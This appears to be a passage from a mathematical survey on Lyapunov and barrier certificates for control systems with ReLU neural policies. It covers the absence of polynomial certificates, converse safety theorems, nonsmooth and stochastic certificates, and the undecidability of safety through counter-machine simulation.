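The size of w's coefficient is at most the average of |w|, which equals the average of w because w is never negative. The cosine averages to zero over a full turn, and so does g, because it is the derivative of a function that returns to its starting value. The average of w is therefore 1.

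For g, the bound comes from factoring p. A classical theorem of Fejér and Riesz writes a positive trigonometric polynomial such as p as |Q(e^(2iθ))|², where Q is an ordinary polynomial of degree at most N:

Q(z) = C(1 − α₁z)(1 − α₂z)…, with every |αⱼ| < 1

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and expanding each logarithm as a power series shows that the coefficient of e^(2iθ) in log p is −(α₁ + α₂ + …). Differentiating multiplies this coefficient by 2i, and dividing by 2N then gives −(i/N)(α₁ + α₂ + …) as the coefficient of e^(2iθ) in g. The sum has at most N terms, each smaller than 1 in absolute value, so this coefficient is also smaller than 1 in absolute value.

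P cannot exist, because 5 cos 2θ = 1 − g − w and the constant 1 contributes nothing to the second coefficient, so 5/2 would have to be less than 1 + 1 = 2. Raising the degree doesn't help, because doubling it doubles both the number of factors that shape the polynomial's level curves and the power of r. The bound does not hold for H because its g is −5 cos 2θ, with a coefficient of size 5/2.

A polynomial with terms of several degrees fails too. Near the origin its lowest-degree terms dominate, and they form a homogeneous polynomial that is never negative and never rises along a run. If this homogeneous polynomial were zero in one direction, it would stay zero as the state turned through all the others. It must therefore be positive everywhere except at the origin, which the Fourier argument rules out. The same reasoning excludes any function with a convergent power series at the origin,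 even on a tiny neighbourhood. Infinitely differentiable certificates do exist, by Kurzweil and Massera's theorem, and exp(−1/H) is one.

With a denominator, the certificate is short:

R = (x² + y²) · ((x² − xy + y²)/(x² + xy + y²))⁵

The fraction equals (1 − s/2)/(1 + s/2) with s = sin 2θ, which is a standard approximation to e^(−s), so its fifth power imitates the exponential in H. To check R, one computes its relative rate of change:

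−2(x⁶ + 7x⁴y² − 3x²y⁴ + y⁶)/((x² − xy + y²)(x² + xy + y²))

Both factors in the denominator are positive. For y ≠ 0, dividing the numerator's bracket by y⁶ and writing t = x²/y² gives t³ + 7t² − 3t + 1. This is positive because t is not negative and 7t² − 3t + 1 has discriminant −19. For y = 0 the bracket is x⁶. A few lines of school algebra therefore certify this system, even though it has no polynomial certificate of any degree.

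Liu and Fitzsimmons found the system with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, an OpenAI model, and checked the main theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer verifies step by step. The theorem covers convergence, the certificate H and the absence of polynomial and power-series certificates. The example works for a range of coefficients. With −a + b cos 2θ in place of −1 + 5 cos 2θ, the system converges whenever a is positive, and no polynomial certifies it if, in addition, |b| ≥ 2(a + 1).

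### Leaving out a small ball

Polynomial certificates fail for the cubic system only near the target, where the margin by which a certificate decreases shrinks to zero. If an engineer excludes a small ball around the target, a polynomial certificate exists for this system and for every other stable system with continuous dynamics.

If V is a continuous certificate of a discrete-time loop, then a closed and bounded level set of V stays closed and bounded when the ball is removed, so the drop V(x) − V(F(x)) has a smallest value m > 0 on what remains. Weierstrass's theorem gives a polynomial p within m/4 of V on the whole level set, so p falls by at least m/2 at every step that starts outside the ball. In continuous time, p must also approximate the gradient of V, which Bernstein polynomials can do. The discrete-time argument needs no derivatives, so it also covers the loop with a kink at 0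 from the previous section, for which no polynomial in x was a certificate.

This gives a weaker conclusion. Since p can't fall by m/2 forever, every run enters the ball, but it may leave again. In continuous time it then stays within the smallest level set of p that contains the ball, which can be much larger than the ball. For H, that level set extends to e⁵, or about 148, times the ball's radius. To guarantee that the state ends up within a centimetre of the target, an engineer using these level sets would have to leave out a ball of radius less than 0.07 millimetres. No certificate could bring the factor much below 34, because actual runs of the cubic system move 34 times further from the target.

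The loss often doesn't affect safety. A level set that contains the initial states and the ball but no unsafe states still proves that a continuous-time loop is safe, whatever happens inside the ball. In discrete time, the engineer must also check that no step from the ball leaves the level set. Only convergence to the target remains unproved, and neural policies rarely converge to it exactly. Practical verifiers often exclude a ball around the target too, because the margin there is too small for their numerical bounds.

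A bigger problem is that, for the cubic system on a fixed outer region, the polynomial's degree must grow without limit as the ball shrinks. If one degree were enough for every ball, we could subtract the constant term from each polynomial and scale its largest remaining coefficient to 1. As the ball shrinks, some sequence of these polynomials would converge to a nonconstant polynomial that never rises along any run, all the way to the target. The Fourier argument excludes such a polynomial.

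Adding friction, in the form of −εx in dx/dt and −εy in dy/dt, has a similar effect. Convergence becomes exponential for any ε > 0, so by Peet's theorem the system has a polynomial certificate on any bounded region. By the same limiting argument, the certificate's degree must grow without limit as ε goes to zero. A system close to one with no polynomial certificate may therefore have only large polynomial certificates.

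### No bound on the degree

Ahmadi and Parrilo used a limit of this kind to show that the number of variables and the degree of a system do not determine how large a certificate it needs. They took a family of cubic systems in the plane with a parameter θ. At θ = 0 the runs are closed curves, and the only polynomials that stay constant along them are constants. For small positive θ the runs spiral slowly inwards, and the degree of a polynomial certificate must grow without bound as θ approaches zero.

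Ahmadi and El Khadir proved that the same happens to the numerators of rational certificates in that family. In a different family, of degree five, one rational function, (x⁴ + y⁴)/(x² + y²), certifies every member, while the polynomial certificates need ever higher degrees. For θ = 0.05, their solver found a rational certificate with a numerator of degree 4, but no homogeneous polynomial certificate below degree 8.

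A bound might still exist if it could also depend on the system's coefficients, but no program can compute one for homogeneous systems in high dimensions. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026) proved in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* that, for every odd degree from 3 upwards and every sufficiently large number of variables, no program can decide whether such a system converges. They too used GPT-5.6 and checked the theorem in Lean.

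Every stable homogeneous system has a rational certificate, and a method of Alfred Tarski decides in finite time whether one of any given degree exists. A program that tries one degree after another will therefore eventually certify every such system. If it could also compute a degree at which to stop, it would decide stability, which is impossible. So no computable function of the system's description, and in particular no polynomial, bounds the degree of these certificates.

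The problem is easier in two variables. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, reported that stability is decidable for homogeneous systems in the plane. A program can therefore decide whether such a system is stable and, if it is, search until it finds a rational certificate, so there is a computable bound on the certificate's size. Ahmadi and Parrilo's family shows only that this bound must depend on the coefficients.

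Korda's earlier undecidability result for linear plants showed that ReLU policies are among the difficult cases. A linear plant controlled by a ReLU policy forms a continuous map made of linear pieces with constant offsets. Shevchenko and colleagues cite a proof by Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis that stability is undecidable for maps of this kind with as few as three state variables. So if a program can always check the certificates in a given language, no computable limit on their size can cover every stable map of this kind.

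### Pairs of matrices

*Lower Bounds on Complexity of Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems* (Ahmadi and Jungers, 2015) gives two-dimensional examples of systems that are hard to certify, which undecidability proofs don't provide. A switched linear system here has two matrices, A₁ and A₂, and at each step an adversary chooses which one multiplies the state. The system is stable under arbitrary switching if every sequence of choices takes every state to 0. A certificate is a function whose value decreases under both matrices at every nonzero state. Every stable pair has a polynomial certificate, and also one that is the maximum of finitely many quadratics. But no fixed degree or number of quadratics is enough for all stable pairs, even for 2×2 matrices.

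Their most explicit example uses matrices from earlier work by Lagarias and Wang. It has two parameters, a whole number k and a number α slightly above 1.

- A₂ turns the state clockwise by 90/k degrees and divides its length by α.
- A₁ sends (x, y) to (0, α^k x), so it discards y and moves x to the vertical axis, enlarged by α^k.

If the state starts at (0, 1), k turns take it to (α^(−k), 0), and A₁ then sends it back to (0, 1). The adversary can therefore complete a cycle of k + 1 steps without shortening the state. If α is below 1/cos(90°/k), any other timing shortens it. For instance, using A₁ one turn early leaves a length of α cos(90°/k), which is less than 1. Multiplying both matrices by a factor γ just below 1 then makes every sequence converge.

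As γ approaches 1, a certificate can decrease less and less during the cycle. In the limit it takes the same value at all k + 1 points, which lie on a quarter turn of a logarithmic spiral. By Rolle's theorem, a homogeneous polynomial of degree m can take the same value at no more than m + 1 points on such an arc. So when γ is close enough to 1, the degree must be at least k. A single quadratic can take the same value at no more than three of the points, so a maximum of quadratics needs at least (k + 1)/3 pieces. Ahmadi and Jungers derived the growth from a more general theorem, in which the degree of a certificate limits the length of the adversary's best cycle.

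In the experiment, α was halfway between 1 and its upper limit, and γ was 1 − 1/(1000k). For k = 7, the lowest degree that worked was 24.

For k = 7, the function x² + y² is a certificate whenever γ is below about 0.91. Ahmadi and Jungers' formal statement of this example sets γ = 1 − 1/k. With the α from their experiment, this γ is small enough that x² + y² is a certificate for every k ≥ 2. To rule out a certificate this simple, the example needs γ much closer to 1, as in the experiment.

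Ahmadi and Jungers' argument proves that no single degree is enough for all stable pairs of 47×47 matrices. They also go too far in claiming that no computable function of the matrix entries bounds the degree. If a program could decide whether a pair is stable, it could then search for a certificate for each stable pair and report its degree, so their claim would imply that stability under arbitrary switching is undecidable. Ahmadi and El Khadir still described that question as open in 2018.

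Mason, Boscain and Chitour had already proved the continuous-time version in *Common Polynomial Lyapunov Functions for Linear Switched Systems* (2004). Their stable pairs of linear systems approach a limit in which the adversary can keep the state on a closed curve forever. The curve joins arcs from the two systems and has no second derivative where they meet, so it cannot be a level curve of a polynomial. As the stable pairs approach this limit, the degrees of the polynomials that certify them must grow without bound.

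### What this means for a ReLU policy

A ReLU policy with zero biases, acting on a linear plant, also multiplies the state by one of several matrices at each step, but here the state determines which one. A function that decreases under every matrix at every state certifies the loop, but the loop can be stable even when no such function exists. The kinked loop from the previous section multiplies positive states by −2 and negative states by −0.25. An adversary who always chose −2 would drive the state to infinity, but the loop never multiplies by −2 twice in a row.

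Lower bounds for arbitrary switching therefore don't automatically apply to ReLU loops. For example, Lagarias and Wang's two matrices can't be the matrices for neighbouring regions of a ReLU loop. The loop is continuous, so the two matrices would have to agree everywhere on the border between the regions, but they agree only at the origin.

A small policy can still reproduce the adversary's cycle. Let the plant be z⁺ = γA₂z + u, where z = (x, y), so that without control the state turns and slowly shrinks. Let the policy be

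u = max(0, x − c|y|) · b, with b = γ(A₁ − A₂)(1, 0)

where c is a large constant. Since |y| = max(y, 0) + max(−y, 0), this policy has three ReLU units. It does nothing until the state enters a thin wedge around the positive horizontal axis. On the axis itself, it changes the step from γA₂z to γA₁z. Elsewhere in the wedge, the next state is almost a weighted average of the two. Stability under arbitrary switching extends to weighted averages of the matrices, so the loop is stable if c is large enough.

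The state can now follow the cycle of k turns and one jump, and it shrinks only because of the factor γ. If γ is close enough to 1, a polynomial certificate must again have degree at least k, even though the loop has two state variables and three ReLU units for every k. Adding the network's own units to the certificate language worked for the kinked loop but doesn't help here. At every point of the cycle except the last, those units equal y, 0 and 0, so they add nothing that a polynomial in the state variables couldn't already express, and the degree must still be at least k − 1.

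The argument does not settle whether these certificates are compact, since the numbers in the plant and the policy need more digits as k grows and γ approaches 1. It does show that a certificate's size can't be predicted from the number of state variables and ReLU units alone. The margin of stability also matters. For k = 7 and γ = 0.9, the same loop has the certificate x² + y² if the wedge is thin enough.

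## Safe systems with no smooth barrier function

Safety is a weaker requirement on a closed loop than convergence. In one sense, every safe loop has a certificate, which is the set of states that its runs can reach. But checking that set requires computing the runs, as Ratschan points out in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (2018).

In discrete time, the reachable set contains the initial states and every state the system can reach from them in finitely many steps. If every step adds new states, the set may have no finite description, and there may be no continuous function that separates it from the unsafe states.

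A point starts at angle 0 on a circle and turns by 1 radian at each step, and the only unsafe state is the angle π. After n steps the angle is n radians, which could equal π, up to full turns, only if π were rational, so the loop is safe. But the point comes within 0.009 radians of the unsafe state after 22 steps and within 0.00004 after 355, and it eventually visits every arc of the circle. A continuous barrier function would have to be at most 0 at every position the point visits, and therefore at every angle, including π, where it must be positive. The set of whole-number angles is still an inductive invariant with a very short description, but confirming that it excludes π requires a proof that π is irrational.

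This loop is safe, but it has no safety margin. An error of 0.0005 radians per step is enough to put the point on π at step 22.

### What the converse theorems assume

*On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, from 2005, contains an early converse theorem for barrier functions in continuous time. Maghenem and Sanfelice (2022), in *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, describe its main assumption as the existence of a differentiable function V that strictly decreases along every run, everywhere. Limit cycles, closed paths that a system follows forever, violate this assumption because V would have to be lower after each lap, even though the system had returned to the same point. Rest states violate it too. If the assumption held, V would decrease at some minimum rate on any closed and bounded region, so every run would leave the region in finite time, whereas most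 controllers are meant to keep the system inside such a region.

In 2016 Rafael Wisniewski and Christoffer Sloth replaced this assumption with one that allows rest states and cycles. Their theorem covers Morse–Smale systems on a compact space. Roughly, these have finitely many rest states and cycles, none of them on the border between attracting and repelling, and every run tends to one of them, which excludes chaotic systems. The theorem also requires a form of robust safety. A system fails this requirement if one run from an initial state approaches a saddle, a rest state that attracts from some directions and repels in others, and another run leads from the saddle to an unsafe state. No single run follows this whole path, because the first never reaches the saddle, but a slight push near the saddle would let the system continue to the unsafe state.

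Ratschan dropped the restriction to Morse–Smale systems but still required robustness. Suppose a disturbance d is added to the system dx/dt = F(x), giving dx/dt = F(x) + d, where d may vary over time but has size at most ε. If the disturbed system is safe for some ε > 0, the safe states form a bounded set, and the sets of initial and unsafe states do not touch, then the original system has a smooth barrier function.

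The proof starts from the set S of states that the disturbed system can reach. An undisturbed run can cross the boundary of S only once, going inwards. If it met the boundary again, a disturbance could steer the state from a point of S near the first meeting to a point outside S near the second, which is impossible because S contains every state that disturbed runs can reach. Each state near the boundary therefore has a well-defined crossing time, which is positive if its run has yet to cross and negative if it has already crossed. Along a run, the crossing time falls by one unit per unit of time. Ratschan showed that the crossing time is continuous, smoothed it slightly and extended it to the whole space to get B.

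*Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, 2020) constructs a barrier function from a Lyapunov function. Under any disturbance smaller than ε, a run that starts just outside S enters it within a short time, so S together with its boundary attracts nearby runs. The converse theorem for convergence to a set then gives a smooth V that is zero on S and decreases along runs outside it, and B = V − c is a barrier function for small c. Liu's version is more useful for neural policies because it requires only that F be Lipschitz, meaning that F stretches distances by at most a bounded factor. This holds on any bounded region for a ReLU policy on a smooth plant. There is also a discrete-time version.

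Liu noticed a gap in Ratschan's proof, which requires some distance between S and the unsafe states. Under dx/dt = −x + d with |d| ≤ 0.2, runs from the interval [−0.1, 0.1] can approach 0.2 but never reach it. The system is therefore robustly safe even if 0.2 is unsafe, but S comes arbitrarily close to 0.2. Defining S with a smaller disturbance bound, such as 0.15, fixes the proof.

A system can have an easy barrier function and still fall outside the first three of these theorems. Maghenem and Sanfelice give the example

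dx/dt = −x − 10y

dy/dt = x

with the unit disc as the initial set and y ≥ 2 as the unsafe set. The function x²/10 + y² − 1 changes at the rate −x²/5 and is a barrier function. But the origin is a rest state, which rules out the 2005 theorem, the plane is not compact, which rules out Wisniewski and Sloth's, and the set of safe states is unbounded, which rules out Ratschan's. Liu's theorem does cover this system, which is robustly safe, because it allows an unbounded safe set when one Lipschitz bound holds on the whole plane.

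### From robust safety to a finite certificate

Robust safety also removes the problem that polynomials had near a target, where a Lyapunov function's margin shrinks to zero. A barrier function only has to decrease near the boundary it defines, and Ratschan's B decreases there at some minimum rate. On a bounded region, a polynomial close enough to B in value and gradient is therefore also a barrier function, although its degree could be arbitrarily high.

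Ratschan also proved that the set of states that disturbed runs reach within some finite time is an inductive invariant, and that it remains invariant under disturbances half as large. Liu left open whether a program could compute a barrier function for every robustly safe system. In discrete time, a program can at least find an inductive invariant made of boxes.

Suppose that F stretches distances by at most a factor L, that the safe states form a bounded set, and that the initial and unsafe states lie some distance apart. Divide the space into boxes of diameter h. Mark every box that touches an initial state, then every box into which F sends some point of a marked box, and repeat until there are no new boxes to mark. The marked boxes form an inductive invariant by construction. Going from box to box amounts to following a run with an error of at most (1 + L)h per step. If this error is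 no more than the disturbance ε that the system tolerates, and h is smaller than the gap between the initial and unsafe states, the marked boxes contain no unsafe state.

For L = 2, ε = 0.1 and a region two units wide in every direction, this takes up to about 7,000 boxes with two state variables, but up to 7 × 10²⁷ with twelve. Robust safety therefore guarantees a finite certificate, but this argument doesn't show that the certificate is short.

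### A barrier function that needs a clock

Without robustness, even a system with simple equations can lack a barrier function of the usual kind. Maghenem and Sanfelice use this one, in polar coordinates:

dr/dt = r² sin²(1/r)

dθ/dt = 1

The only initial state is the origin, and every other state is unsafe. The system is safe because the origin is an equilibrium. Infinitely many circles surround it, with radii 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on. On each circle, dr/dt is zero and the state goes round forever. Between neighbouring circles, trajectories spiral outwards from the smaller to the larger.

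Suppose a continuous function B of the state never increases along runs. B is constant on each circle, since the state keeps returning to the same points. A run that starts close to one circle ends up close to the next larger one, so B is no higher on the larger circle. B on the largest circle is therefore at most its value on any smaller circle. As the circles shrink to the origin, these values tend to B at the origin, which is at most 0. But a barrier function must be positive on the largest circle, because that circle is unsafe.

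The argument still works if only the states with r ≥ 1/π are unsafe, which leaves a wide gap. In that version, however, r² − 1/(4π²) passes the weaker test that applies the inequality only on the boundary. The boundary is the circle of radius 1/(2π), where r does not change. Maghenem and Sanfelice cite a theorem that accepts this test when F is Lipschitz and the gradient of B is nonzero on the boundary. Whether a system has a barrier function can thus depend on which of the standard definitions an author uses. (They also call F smooth. Its first derivative in fact keeps oscillating near the origin, but using exp(−1/r) in place of one factor r makes F infinitely differentiable without affecting the argument.)

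Letting B depend on time as well repairs the example. Define B(t, x) as the distance from the origin that the run through x had t time units earlier. To find a formula, note that cot(1/r) increases at a constant rate of 1 along every run. For a state between the circles of radius 1/((k+1)π) and 1/(kπ),

B(t, x) = 1/(kπ + arccot(cot(1/r) − t))

where arccot takes values between 0 and π. (The published formula has t/2 instead of t, because of a slip in the conversion to polar coordinates.) B is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. Along a run that starts at time 0 it stays equal to the starting radius, so it never increases.

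At a fixed state, B falls over time. At r = 2/(3π), B starts at 0.212, reaches 0.162 at time 10 and tends to 0.159, the radius of the next smaller circle. In the limit, B is constant between neighboring circles and jumps at each circle.

Maghenem and Sanfelice proved that such a repair is always possible if F is Lipschitz, the initial set is closed and no run escapes to infinity in finite time. Their general B(t, x) is the smallest distance between the initial set and the run through x over the past t time units. Computing it requires running the system backwards for arbitrarily long times, so outside special cases like this one, the theorem shows that a certificate exists but doesn't provide a usable one.

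### Policies that must pick a side

Kinks and jumps also arise when an engineer is still looking for a policy. The matching certificate is a control Lyapunov function: V is positive away from the target, and at every other state some action makes it fall. In 1983 Zvi Artstein described a plant that has no smooth one:

dx/dt = (y² − x²)u

dy/dt = −2xyu

The action u lies between −1 and 1. It determines the speed and direction of travel but not the path, which is either a circle touching the horizontal axis at the origin or the axis itself. The state can reach the origin by going either way around any of these circles. If V is smooth, it has a highest point on each circle, where its slope along the circle is zero. The state can only move along the circle, so V's rate of change at that point is zero whatever the action.

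Continuous policies fail for a similar reason. If the policy goes clockwise on one part of the circle and anticlockwise on another, its output must be zero somewhere in between, and the state gets stuck there. If it always goes the same way round, some runs that start right next to the target make a full lap before settling there, so the target is not stable. ReLU networks are continuous, so none of them can stabilise this plant.

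A function with a kink works:

V = √(4x² + 3y²) − |x|

V falls under u = 1 when x is positive and under u = −1 when x is negative. On the vertical axis, where V has a ridge, it falls under both actions.

Roger Brockett's integrator is a simplified model of a vehicle that cannot slide sideways:

dx/dt = u, dy/dt = v, dz/dt = xv − yu

A series of manoeuvres, as in parallel parking, takes any state to the origin. But Brockett proved that a continuous policy can stabilise a plant only if the plant can produce every sufficiently small velocity using states and actions near zero. This plant cannot produce a velocity purely in the z direction, because that would need u = v = 0, which makes dz/dt zero as well. This restriction does not apply to a policy that chooses from a list of actions and holds each for a short time, because its output can jump.

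V has no gradient at a kink, so the condition ∇V·F < 0 is undefined there. Grüne, Sperl and Chatterjee, in *Representation of practical nonsmooth control Lyapunov functions by piecewise affine functions*, use the Dini derivative instead. They take a short step of length t in the direction of motion, divide the change in V by t, and find the lowest limit as t shrinks to zero.

Artstein's V is the smaller of two functions, √(4x² + 3y²) − x and √(4x² + 3y²) + x, which are smooth away from the origin. To show that a minimum like this falls at a kink, it is enough to show that one of the functions that tie there falls. V equals that function at the kink and is nowhere above it, so V falls at least as fast. For a maximum, all the tied functions have to fall.

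A ReLU network can have both kinds of kink, so a conservative verifier tests the gradient of every linear piece that meets at a kink. Maghenem and Sanfelice list this as a sufficient condition. The test is too strict on Artstein's ridge. With u = 1, one gradient gives a rate of −y² and the other gives +y², so the test fails even though V decreases. This problem does not arise in discrete time, because the condition V(F(x)) < V(x) contains no derivative.

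Grüne and colleagues also asked whether a ReLU network can represent such functions. They assumed that V is the minimum of finitely many smooth functions. This held in every example they could find in the literature, though no theorem guarantees it. Under this assumption, a ReLU network can serve as a control Lyapunov function outside a small ball around the target, and its depth grows at most logarithmically with the number of smooth functions. Their construction interpolates V on a grid, so the network's width can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

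Obstacles create the same need to choose. A robot with a pillar between it and its target must pass left or right, and a continuous policy cannot switch between the two without getting stuck somewhere. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (Mestres and Cortés, 2024) shows that if the unsafe set has a bounded piece, such as the pillar, no single smooth function of the standard type certifies both safety and convergence. There is also no strictly compatible pair, meaning a control Lyapunov function and a control barrier function for which some action always satisfies both conditions with room to spare. A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and some action must keep h from falling faster than a limit that depends on h and shrinks to zero at the boundary.

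Mestres and Cortés proved that, for bounded safe sets and under further conditions, a strictly compatible pair exists if one controller satisfies the barrier condition strictly and another stabilises the target. When the safe set is unbounded, even a barrier function alone must be chosen carefully. For the plant dx/dt = xy + 1, dy/dt = −y + u with safe set x ≥ 0, the obvious choice h = x fails because x can fall arbitrarily fast when y is very negative. The function e^y·x describes the same safe set and works because it always increases when u = 0.

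### Barrier functions that may rise for a few steps

Some authors keep barrier functions simple by relaxing the conditions. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use the following version in discrete time, with a whole number k and an allowance ε:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state;
- B(x) > (k − 1)ε for every unsafe state;
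- if B(x) ≤ (k − 1)ε, then B(F(x)) ≤ B(x) + ε;
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(Fᵏ(x)) ≤ B(x).

B is then at most 0 at steps 0, k, 2k and so on, and between those steps it can rise to at most (k − 1)ε.

The kinked loop for which no polynomial in x was a Lyapunov function is a good test. It sends a positive x to −2x and a negative x to −0.25x. Let the initial states be those from −1 to 1 and the unsafe states those with |x| > 2. No function x² − c is an ordinary barrier function here, because a symmetric interval around 0 never maps into itself. With k = 2 and ε = 3, however, B(x) = x² − 1 works. It rises by at most 3 in one step from any state where B ≤ 0, which is the only place the third condition is needed when k = 2, and two steps always halve x. An ordinary barrier function also exists, (x + 2)(x − 1), but it has to be built around the asymmetric interval from −2 to 1.

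Alavi and colleagues state that k-step barrier functions, like ordinary ones in discrete time, exist exactly when the system is safe, so the relaxation allows simpler functions but does not certify any additional systems. It also requires the verifier to analyse k copies of the policy in a row. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) also widens the choice of templates by using sets of functions instead of a single one, and combines this with the k-step idea.

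Wooding and colleagues trained neural networks to meet the k-step conditions and checked them with a solver on three nonlinear examples. They describe the dynamics as unknown, but the method requires noise-free data from one run and a list that includes every term in the true equations. With enough data, solving linear equations then gives the coefficients of those terms.

### Noise as a source of smoothness

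Random noise changes the problem, because a closed loop may then be safe only with a certain probability. Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, gives an exact condition for discrete time. The probability of staying safe for ever from a state x₀ is at least p if and only if there is a function v, nowhere negative, with these properties:

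- v(x₀) ≤ 1 − p;
- v(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state;
- at every safe state, the expected value of v one step later is at most v(x).

Suppose a counter goes up or down by 1 with equal probability, stops for good at 0 and becomes unsafe at 10. The function v(x) = x/10 stays the same on average. A counter that starts at 1 therefore stays safe with probability at least 0.9.

To prove the "only if" part, Xue takes v to be the probability of ever becoming unsafe. Like the reachable set, this choice restates the claim, and v may have jumps. Two later papers show that noise can remove these jumps.

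*Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) studies the probability of reaching a target without becoming unsafe on the way. The existence theorem assumes that this probability strictly exceeds the required level, and that noise spreads out the next state so that it has only a tiny chance of landing in any set of tiny volume. Xue approximates a discontinuous certificate with a continuous function that is accurate except on a set of tiny volume. The next state rarely lands there, so the expected values hardly change, and the strict margin leaves room for this small error. A polynomial can then replace the continuous function. The dynamics only have to be continuous in the state, so the theorem covers ReLU policies on continuous plants. If the dynamics are polynomial, a sum-of-squares search is certain to succeed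 at some degree.

Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, proves a similar result for continuous time. The probability of staying safe until a given time obeys an equation like the heat equation, whose solutions are smooth even when the starting data are not. The result requires noise that acts in every direction at every safe state. In a bounded safe set, such noise eventually pushes every run out, so the guarantee can cover only a limited time.

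Neither paper bounds the degree of the polynomial. Many machines also fall outside both theorems, because noise directly affects only some of their state variables. For example, a gust of wind changes a drone's velocity directly, but its position only through the velocity.

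## Neural policies that simulate a counter machine

On a bounded region, every robustly safe system has a finite certificate. Without robustness, a safe policy may lack other kinds of certificate as well as a smooth barrier function. For any given checking program, some safe ReLU policies have no certificate of any length that the program accepts. The proof constructs a policy that simulates a counter machine and is safe exactly when the machine runs forever.

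### A computer with two counters

A two-counter machine has two counters, c₀ and c₁, which hold whole numbers from 0 upwards, and a numbered list of instructions. The last line is STOP. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, allow three instructions on the other lines:

- INC(i) adds 1 to counter i and moves to the next line;
- DEC(i) subtracts 1 from counter i, unless it is already 0, and moves to the next line;
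- JZ(i, m) jumps to line m if counter i is 0, and otherwise moves to the next line.

The machine starts on line 0 with both counters at 0. Its full state at any moment is three numbers, the current line p and the values of the two counters.

Such a machine can run any computer program, though very slowly. One counter can hold several numbers, such as a and b stored as 2ᵃ3ᵇ, while the other is scratch space for multiplying and dividing. Marvin Minsky showed in a 1967 textbook that no program can decide, for every two-counter machine, whether it ever reaches STOP.

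For some machines, it is obvious whether they halt. Let line 0 be INC(0), line 1 be JZ(1, 0) and line 2 be STOP. The machine adds 1 to c₀, finds that c₁ is 0, and jumps back to line 0. It repeats this forever and never reaches STOP.

### One step of the machine as a ReLU network

Schilling and Zimmermann's policy reads p, c₀ and c₁ and outputs their next values. The plant only copies the action into the state, x⁺ = u, so each step of the closed loop is one step of the machine. The unsafe states are those on the STOP line.

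The network needs a way to test whether a number is zero. Three ReLU units can do it:

h(t) = max(t + 1, 0) − 2·max(t, 0) + max(t − 1, 0)

This function is 1 at t = 0 and 0 at every other whole number. For an instruction on line ℓ, a = h(p − ℓ) is therefore 1 if the machine is on that line and 0 otherwise. DEC and JZ also depend on whether their counter c is zero. If the program has k lines, z = h(p − ℓ − kc) is 1 when the machine is on line ℓ and c is 0. When c is 1 or more, p − ℓ − kc is negative, so z is 0.

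Each instruction becomes a gadget, a small piece of network that computes new values p′ and c′:

- INC: p′ = p + a and c′ = c + a;
- DEC: p′ = p + a and c′ = c − a + z;
- JZ with target m: p′ = p + a + (m − ℓ − 1)z.

A gadget whose line is not the current one has a = z = 0 and copies its input. The network runs the k − 1 gadgets in parallel and adds their outputs. One gadget carries out its instruction and the other k − 2 copy the old state, so the output layer subtracts the old state k − 2 times. On the STOP line, all the gadgets copy the old state, so the state does not change.

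When the three-line program above is in the state p = 1, c₀ = 5, c₁ = 0, the gadget for line 0 has a = h(1) = 0 and outputs (1, 5, 0). The gadget for line 1 has a = h(0) = 1 and z = h(1 − 1 − 3·0) = 1, so p′ = 1 + 1 + (0 − 1 − 1) = 0 and it outputs (0, 5, 0). The two outputs sum to (1, 10, 0). Subtracting the old state once leaves (0, 5, 0), which returns the machine to line 0 with its counters unchanged. If c₁ were 2 instead, z would be h(−6) = 0 and p′ would be 2, the STOP line.

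The reachability problem asks whether a closed loop ever enters a given set of states. Schilling and Zimmermann used this kind of construction to prove the problem undecidable for ReLU policies with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and integer weights, even with a single initial state and a plant that only copies. They also describe a version with one hidden layer, which takes seven loop steps for each machine step and needs more state variables for longer programs. The gadgets written with h avoid both the slowdown and the extra variables. They need one hidden layer and three state variables, and only the width of the layer grows with the program.

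Schilling and Zimmermann call the value of their encoding "mainly pedagogical", because others had already found undecidability in recurrent neural networks, which feed their output back as input. A policy acting on a plant also feeds its output back as input, through the plant.

Proving such a policy safe can be as hard as proving a major mathematical theorem. Suppose the machine searches for positive whole numbers x, y, z and n, with n greater than 2, such that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, and stops if it finds them. Fermat's last theorem implies that the machine never stops, so the policy is safe. A proof that the policy is safe would also prove the theorem, which was not proved until the 1990s.

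### Why some certificates are missing

Let a checker be a program that reads a policy and a proposed certificate, always finishes, and accepts only if the policy is safe. Suppose that some checker accepted at least one certificate for every safe policy. Two searches, run in alternation, would then decide whether any given policy is safe:

- simulate the policy from its initial state, one step at a time, and look for an unsafe state;
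- go through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, and give each one to the checker.

The first search ends if the policy is unsafe and the second ends if it is safe, so together they would decide safety for every counter-machine policy. No program can do this, so every checker must leave out some safe policies, for which it accepts no certificate of any length. It must leave out infinitely many, because a programmer could fix a finite number of gaps by adding a list of exceptions.

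The argument also works for a whole region of initial states, where simulating one run at a time would not be enough. A ReLU network maps a polyhedron to a finite union of polyhedra, so if the plant is piecewise linear, a program can compute all states reachable in one step, then in two, and so on. Schilling and Zimmermann proved a more general version, which covers simple models of adaptive cruise control.

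The argument applies to any form of certificate, including a barrier function or a formal proof that uses all of standard mathematics, but the checker has to be fixed before the policy is chosen. For any single safe policy, some sound checker accepts it, because a program that accepts only that policy, whatever the certificate, never accepts an unsafe one. An engineer can therefore always extend a sound checker to cover another safe policy, but no sound checker will cover them all.

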